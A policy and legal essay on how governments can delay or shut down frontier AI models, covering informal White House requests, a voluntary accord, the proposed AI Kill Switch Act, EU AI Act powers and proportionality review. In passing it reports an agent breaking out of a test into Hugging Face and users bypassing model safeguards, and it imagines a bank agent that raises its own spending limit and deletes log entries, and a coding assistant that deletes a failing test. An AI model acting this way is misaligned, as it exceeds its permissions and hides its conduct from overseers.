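Officials made informal requests before the order existed. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi wrote in May that Anthropic had wanted to give more companies access to Mythos through its Project Glasswing and that the White House had said no. He doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the decision. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk, complied anyway.

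OpenAI received a similar request in June, after it had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, it announced that "at their request" it would start with a limited preview for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". He said OpenAI had been planning an open launch and was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

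These statements, which the Center for American Progress quotes, are good evidence that the request changed the launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed out of fear. Its managers may have thought a short delay was sensible for a model with strong hacking abilities, or wanted to please a government that buys the company's products. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, but it is easy to accept because the whole industry had watched two models disappear within hours.

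It is also unclear how much control the government had over the partners. Some accounts say that officials vetted them, but OpenAI's statement says only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials approved each organisation or that they received a list. If they approved each one, they decided which companies got a valuable tool before their competitors.

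All four steps were present. Officials made a request, and the Commerce Department had just shown that it could punish. No published criterion said when it would do so again, and even the unpublished framework was still weeks away. Because OpenAI agreed, nobody had an order to contest. Twelve days of limited access probably did little harm. The more lasting effect may be on OpenAI's next launch, because its managers now have reason to find out what officials want before announcing a date, and to be more cautious about criticising them in the meantime.

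### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord of 29 September is easier to judge than the framework because Trump published it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the monitoring covers training as well as deployment.

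No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted that the accord's measures might later become law.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it. The body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders have a good deal of authority in their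 other jobs.

The task force first acted after an accident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. It told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In a joint message quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders warned that late reports, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The same article reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The companies were therefore warned without a rule defining a late report or an adequate fix.

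Two of the vice chairs have described what might happen to uncooperative companies. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael vowed in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate with the government. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and he may have attached conditions. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Kupor as saying, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies". He went on to discuss independent audits, government checks on compliance, and using existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility.

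The two approaches differ in what they penalize and how easily a company can contest the penalty, and both matter for legitimacy. If Kupor's colleagues sue a company because its product broke into someone's computers, the penalty is for the break-in, and the company can defend itself in court. The News International's *How the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety* reports that legal experts doubt current hacking and liability laws fit AI models well, but a judge can resolve that question. Michael's threat, at least as reported, would penalize a company for not cooperating. Cooperation could mean reporting an accident, delaying a launch or dropping a contract term. Congress has also exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review, so a company would find this penalty especially hard to contest.

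The threat could also undermine the task force's own plans. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said he wants dialogue between government and industry to be "candid and comprehensive". According to Stan, Michael will build the system through which companies report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. But if an engineer found a way around her company's safeguards, her managers would have a reason to describe the problem as mildly as they could. A report about such a bypass preceded the order that took Fable 5 offline, and the official receiving the engineer's report has spoken of using export controls again. Clayton is considering mandatory reporting, which would help if the rules also defined what officials may do with the reports.

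On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders said it would use legal tools as a deterrent and press companies to maintain internal safeguards. Coordination can prevent prosecutors from working against each other, but it also makes it easier for an official to trade leniency in a criminal case for a favour elsewhere. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

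On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines for the voluntary accord. They are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", but the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody had fully defined these areas. The task force's recommendations are due in mid-February.

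A public promise can also become enforceable through federal law, which lets the FTC act against companies that deceive consumers. If a signatory told the public that it had an independent auditor and never hired one, the FTC might have a case. Any penalty would at least be for a specific false statement, which the company could dispute with evidence.

### Persuasion and coercion in American law

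American courts have long distinguished requests from disguised orders, mainly in disputes about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The commission argued that it could not punish anyone and had only given advice. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional. It found that the distributor had not acted voluntarily, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

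Like that commission, the Super Intelligence Force has no power to punish but works closely with officials who do. After *Bantam Books*, it could not defend a threat simply by saying that it lacks statutory authority.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of punishment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use their powers to suppress its views through a third party. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat,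 and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

| Consideration | The GPT-5.6 request | Michael's remarks on export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | OpenAI described it as a request, but the officials' words are not public | A vow, in The Information's paraphrase |
| Power over the company | Strong, since the Commerce Department had just used export controls | Indirect, since the Commerce Department and not the Pentagon runs export controls |
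| Perceived threat | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Mention of bad consequences | None on the public record | Yes |

On this evidence, the request to OpenAI was probably lawful persuasion, and Michael's remarks are closer to coercion. But comparisons with *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would not decide either case, because those rulings protect speech. A request to delay a model because it is good at hacking is not obviously an attempt to suppress anyone's views, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The rulings would apply much more directly if officials asked a developer to change what its assistant says about politics. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly make such changes a condition of release, though it offers no evidence that they have.

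*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) adds a practical obstacle. Two states and several social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that officials caused the restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The Court therefore did not decide whether the pressure was coercive.

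A customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have met part of this test more easily, because Altman said publicly that the government's request had changed the launch. But the preview lasted less than two weeks, and to get an injunction she would have had to show that she was likely to be shut out again in the same way. OpenAI could have made a stronger case, but it also had the most to lose from suing.

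The legal test depends heavily on what officials communicated. The bar owner would probably lose in court if the licensing officer had been polite and never mentioned the inspectors, even though everyone in the city knew about them. A republican theorist would still object to the officer's power to send inspectors as he pleased, because that power is the reason she closed.

### The case for informal agreements

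Defenders of informal agreements can point to their speed, since a legislature may need years to pass a law on a danger that developers discover in a week. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 began the day OpenAI announced it and ended when officials were satisfied. A fixed statutory waiting period might have lasted longer and also applied to harmless models. Thezvi, who supports formal review of the most dangerous models, notes that voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has not noticeably slowed releases.

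Companies also have more influence over a negotiated arrangement than over most laws. Their executives helped get the access period cut by two-thirds before Trump signed the order. Amazon's founder and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord. If the government never holds this against their companies, that will be good evidence that they were free to refuse.

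The companies that take part also benefit. Altman endorsed the June order. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is worth money, and official approval may reassure customers. Kupor also argues that slowing American developers would not stop other countries from advancing.

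The need for speed is the best of these arguments. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes have to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But that need doesn't explain why the framework was still secret months after the administration finished it, since an official can make a request quickly and publish it the same day.

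Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom thezvi discusses, argues that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. A large developer can call the White House to ask what "trusted partner" means, while a small one has to guess.

The benefits to companies are even weaker evidence of freedom, since people who depend on a powerful person's goodwill often do well by pleasing him. Customers who have to wait for a model get none of these benefits and had no part in the agreement.

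Parties to some voluntary agreements can leave without penalty. A developer can presumably leave the federal framework too, but no published document says that officials will not use export controls or procurement rules to punish it for leaving.

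## Approval and shutdown powers written into statute

A statute could settle what the voluntary framework leaves open, including when officials may act against a model, what they must prove and how long an order lasts. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in the second half of 2026. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. But a statute can also give officials the same discretion they used to exercise by phone, so it restrains them only if its wording limits that discretion.

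### Five parts of a power

Any power to stop a model has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a range of measures, a time limit and a decision-maker. Loose wording of any of these lets officials abuse the power, while tight wording can leave them unable to use it when they should.

| Part | Loose wording | Abuse it allows | Tight wording | Failure it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If the minister considers a model contrary to the public interest" | The minister bans a critic's harmless model | "If a model has caused at least ten deaths" | Officials see the danger but have to wait for the deaths |
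| Evidence | "On any information available" | A rival's anonymous tip is enough | "On proof beyond reasonable doubt" | Attackers use the model while officials finish testing it |
| Measures | "Any action the minister thinks fit" | The minister demands changes to the model's political answers | "Disabling the function that caused the harm" | The model does the same harm through another function |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | A temporary order becomes a permanent ban | "For 72 hours, without renewal" | The order lapses before the developer has a fix |
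| Decision-maker | "The minister or the minister's delegate" | An aide with a grudge signs the order | "Five agencies, acting unanimously" | One slow agency blocks an urgent order |

The order in Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice". Even after lifting it, the Commerce Department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

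A loose limit on a shutdown power does less damage if the other limits are strict. Officials could reasonably act on weak evidence if they could only disable one function for three days, but the same evidence should not be enough for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. The legislature would also have to stop officials from repeatedly reissuing the three-day order on the same facts.

The evidence standard is particularly easy to get wrong for rare disasters. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they could not stop a model with a 5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic. A better rule would require officials to show that the model probably has a dangerous ability, without having to predict how people will use it. The legislature would decide in advance which abilities are dangerous enough to justify action.

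### Proportionality

Even a well-drafted power leaves officials to choose among measures, and courts in Germany, Canada and the EU review those choices for proportionality. The review usually applies four tests in sequence, and a measure that fails any one of them is unlawful.

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must pursue a purpose that the state is entitled to pursue.
2. **Suitability.** It must help to achieve that purpose.
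3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would achieve the purpose equally well.
4. **Balance.** The harm it does must not be out of proportion to the good.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent raises its own spending limit, sends €150 million to the wrong accounts and deletes the entries from its log. The model behind the agent also schedules operations in 300 hospitals. A minister orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere.

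Preventing a second loss is a legitimate aim, but the order would fail immediately if the minister's actual aim was to help a rival developer. The shutdown is also suitable, unless the fault lay in the bank's own software, because another model would then make the same mistake.

Necessity is harder to establish. The developer offers to cut the model off from payment systems within two hours, without affecting the hospitals. If that would reliably prevent another loss, the full shutdown is unlawful. But the agent has already changed one restriction and hidden the change, so the minister can reasonably doubt that another would hold. Assuming he is right, the order passes the necessity test.

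He then has to weigh the danger against the cost to the hospitals and other users. His advisers estimate a 5% chance of another failure in the coming week, which would cost €2 billion, so the expected loss is €100 million. Shutting the model down costs its users €30 million a week, which is less than the expected loss, so the order is justified. A week later the developer finds and corrects the fault, and the chance of another failure falls to 0.5% a week. The expected loss is now €10 million, a third of what the shutdown costs, so the minister should lift the order.

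These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses. A cancelled operation also causes more than financial harm. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis has criticised balancing for this reason, arguing that judges pretend to measure things that have no common unit. His criticism mostly concerns the fourth test. In practice, judges can rely heavily on the necessity test, because they can ask the developer and the minister for evidence about whether a milder measure would have worked.

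Proportionality does not answer Pettit's objection to unchecked power, since it applies to one order at a time.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it imposes duties on them and lets the Commission, the EU's executive body, intervene if they fail to meet those duties. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a tenth of the threshold Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

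The Commission's powers become more intrusive in stages:

- **Article 91** lets it request documents and information. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose.
- **Article 92** lets its AI Office test a model, either because the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
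- **Article 93** lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 94** gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.
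- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that refuses a Commission "request" under Article 93 can be fined, so the request is an order. The Commission must also identify the law it is using, unlike the American officials who asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

Article 93 oddly sets a stricter condition for requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk than for withdrawing a model, which is much more drastic. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern", but the withdrawal clause requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could argue that proportionality binds every EU institution, and that the Commission can hardly show a withdrawal is necessary without testing the model. This is a good argument,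 but the legislature could have made it unnecessary by repeating the evaluation condition in the withdrawal clause.

The Act also provides a better way to reach agreements than the private talks that ended the Fable 5 dispute. During a "structured dialogue", a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and close the matter.

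### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest American equivalent is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. But the secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions by rule every year and could consider any factor he found relevant, so a start-up could not be sure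 of staying outside the law.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it
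- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

This trigger is too narrow in some cases. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" and presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 dispute. The trigger probably applies to neither. In the Fable 5 case, users bypassed safeguards, and nobody publicly alleged that the model had pursued its own goals or killed anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The department could argue that the test ended once the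 agent escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The trigger is too broad in other cases, because it requires a minimum level of harm for only one kind of incident. For example, an AI assistant asked to repair some code might delete the test that exposed the fault. It would arguably have pursued a goal that nobody intended, which could count as a loss of control. The secretary could then issue an order, and only the requirement that the order be "proportionate" would stop him from shutting the assistant down for everyone.

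The bill does not set out the four tests of proportionality. It requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but does not mention the burden the order places on users. When writing rules on what developers must be able to do, the secretary has to consider graduated steps and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not repeat this duty for emergency orders, although that is when a hospital would need it most.

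An order could also block individual accounts that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the developer's terms of service. This makes sense if a hacker is using the model. But after an incident involving one group of users, an official might be tempted to block a troublesome journalist as well, and the bill gives account holders no way to appeal.

The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no standard of proof.

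| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of a duty, or a systemic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Evidence | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk-reduction measures | No stated standard |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall | Full shutdown |
| Time limit on the measure | None stated | None stated |
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
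| Hearing before the measure | Normally yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day |

A developer with a turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum European fine of $1.2 billion, an amount the American fine would reach after 60 days. Few companies would disobey either kind of order long enough to find out whether it was lawful. The secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing the American fine, but not before shutting the model down.

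Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is good evidence that voters support the duty on developers, but they could support it without wanting officials to have the power to order a shutdown. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January.

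### Other choices of decision-maker

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to bring the bill forward without a full debate, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would largely address that concern. Kennedy's bill gives officials almost no power to abuse, but the public would have to rely on managers who lose money whenever they use the switch.

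Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could therefore act before anyone dies. However, the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which hardly narrows it, so any real limit would have to come from the meaning of "catastrophic".

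Senate negotiators have discussed giving federal courts a larger role when the government wants to block a model, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters report. The commerce secretary would also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean.

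Anthropic has its own draft, which Politico revealed in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

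Each part of this draft is narrowly drawn, and Anthropic, the company that wrote it, could be subject to the first order. Going by Politico's description, the list of dangers apparently leaves out a model that helped someone make nerve gas. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's best feature is that it requires a judge's agreement. The high threshold is harder to defend, since a judge could examine the evidence for a smaller disaster just as well.

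### Code as speech

An American law that required approval before release would also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that encryption source code is speech, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to get a court's decision.

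*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The panel had also limited its reasoning to encryption source code, which trained people can read, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks.

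Even if publishing weights is speech, the government might be allowed to restrict it because of what the weights can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not its message. By the same reasoning, an approval rule based on a test of a model's hacking ability would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, much better than a rule based on whether a model spreads political misinformation.

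The Supreme Court has also said how a state must run an approval scheme for speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court reversed his conviction and required three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban.
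2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing position.
3. The court must decide promptly.

If a law on AI models followed *Freedman*, a developer could release its model unless officials went to court by a fixed date. Anthropic's draft includes the first *Freedman* safeguard, requiring the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Under Lieu's bill, the developer has to go to court instead, the order stays in force while the case is pending, and the secretary's failure to respond counts against the developer.

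In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit rule for park events did not need all these safeguards because it applied regardless of what people said there. The city still needed clear standards and had to let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The government would argue that a test of a model's hacking or weapons-making ability is more like a park permit than film censorship.

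### Whether an approval law could survive

A new statute would have a large advantage over the June export order because it could grant approval and shutdown powers explicitly. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide an issue of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to reject the agency's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the plan relied on a vague and rarely used part of an old statute. A power to decide who may use the most advanced AI would probably be just as significant.

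How the doctrine applies to national security is less clear. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never used it in that field. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The Commerce Department could therefore still defend an order like the one against Fable 5. If Congress plainly gave an agency the power to block a model, the doctrine would mostly stop being an obstacle.

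Defenders of approval can argue that Congress could write a clear law, limit it to listed abilities, and make officials go to court quickly. Most frontier models are hosted services, and the law already requires licences for many services without treating them as speech. Preventing mass deaths is also one of the strongest interests a government can have. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

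These powers are most open to legal doubt when applied to open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. A researcher who posts weights online with a paper explaining them resembles Bernstein much more than a company selling a hosted service does. And because nobody can recall published weights, the state has to act before publication, which is when American courts are most suspicious. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

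Shutdown powers do little once people have copied a model's weights. Lieu's bill probably does not cover a laboratory that only publishes weights, because it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar mechanism. The European Commission could request a recall, but the developer would have no way to carry it out.

Foreign models make suitability harder to show. An American ban on one open model would achieve little if people could download an equally dangerous Chinese one. The government likewise gave up the *Progressive* case after others published similar information.

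The most defensible law would delay the release of open weights for a short, fixed period while officials ran a published list of tests. Officials would need a court order to extend the delay. Developers could offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime, so researchers would have some access while they waited for the weights. This would still be a prior restraint if publishing weights is speech, but it would come close to what *Freedman* allows. A general power to forbid open models would be much less likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

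### Emergencies

Some dangers leave no time for a hearing, so many legal systems let officials act first and justify themselves later. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposed an unusual version of this, arguing that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law, provided they admit it openly and let the public decide whether to forgive or punish them. Gross feared that if judges interpreted the law more broadly to cover an emergency, the broader interpretation would remain after the emergency ended.

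His proposal depends on officials confessing, and an official who gets a model withdrawn with a phone call may never have to. A frightened public may also forgive too easily. A statute can instead authorise an immediate order that lapses unless the official publishes reasons within a day or two and gets someone else's agreement within a week. A developer could then rely on a deadline instead of public opinion.

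The Roman dictatorship is an old republican model for such powers. In a crisis, a consul named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, to carry out a particular task such as winning a war. The dictator had extraordinary authority but could hold it for no more than six months. Niccolò Machiavelli admired the office because its holder had a limited term and purpose and could not abolish the city's other institutions. The office also separated the person who declared the emergency from the person who gained power from it, whereas Lieu's bill would give both roles to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

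The Roman example is also a warning, because rules that had worked for centuries could not restrain a general whose army was already in the city. Sulla took the dictatorship in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a modern version for responding to terrorism in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need more support, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a similar but simpler rule, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

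Under Ackerman's rule, one party could rarely extend an emergency by itself. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 to 44 in November 2026. They could approve the first extension alone, but they would need four Republican votes for the second, 14 for the third and 24 for any after that.

Ackerman's idea assumes that the danger will fade, as the risk of a second attack may, but a model that can help design a pathogen will be just as dangerous in six months. A fifth of the legislature could then end a restriction that everyone still needed. The best answer is to use those months to pass an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority. Legislators are also better suited to emergencies that affect every developer. Courts should decide whether one company's model stays offline, since legislators might vote on whether they liked the company.

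Automatic expiry would be valuable in either case because officials would have to show that the danger still exists before extending an order. Without it, an order stays in force until the developer persuades someone to end it. Expiry can fail if renewal becomes routine, so a second order should require new evidence or an account of what the developer has failed to fix.

### Private verifiers

Other reformers want the state to license private bodies to examine developers, so that it relies less on its own officials' judgment. A California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body designated by the state certified them. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization"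 with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who would then consider an emergency order.

Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants Congress to set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let competing verifiers improve how they check it. This would avoid writing a test into statute that becomes useless within a year. It could also give the government access to expertise it struggles to hire. A president with a grudge against one developer would find it harder to invent a danger if an outside body had examined the model and found none.

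Critics doubt that bodies paid by developers will be strict with them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Anthropic's draft would forbid developers from tying an evaluator's payment to the result. That helps, but evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient, because a developer can hire someone else the next year.

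An agency could assign verifiers to developers for fixed terms so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. But verifiers would then have less reason to compete, and competition is the main advantage Fathom claims for the system.

Private verification also leaves officials with discretion. If the Commerce Department could withdraw a verifier's licence at will, an official could pressure a developer through its verifier. The verifier might refer a doubtful case to protect its business, and the developer would see only an independent finding. A law could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for withdrawing a licence and requiring verifiers to publish their reasons when they refer a model.

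State laws are another protection if verifiers or federal officials miss something. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released new bill text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If her version passed, a state could require a developer to report an accident that its federally licensed verifier had missed.

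## Making intervention answerable

The FRONTIER Act would make developers open their records to outside inspectors. Officials should also have to explain to someone why they delayed a model or left a dangerous one alone. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a minister or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

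The consequences can be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot give an agency orders, but they can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister. Bovens counts this as accountability. In his view, answering to a forum differs from merely handing over information because a penalty is possible, even if nobody imposes it. The four House members who sent Lutnick twelve questions about the Fable 5 order could criticise his conduct but could not compel a reply. A committee that could subpoena him would be a forum in Bovens's sense.

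By this definition, publishing documents is not enough, because no one in particular has to read them and officials don't have to respond to anyone who does. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because people comment on the plan before they can judge how officials carry it out. Even if the White House published its whole framework for reviewing AI models, a developer with a complaint would still need somewhere to take it.

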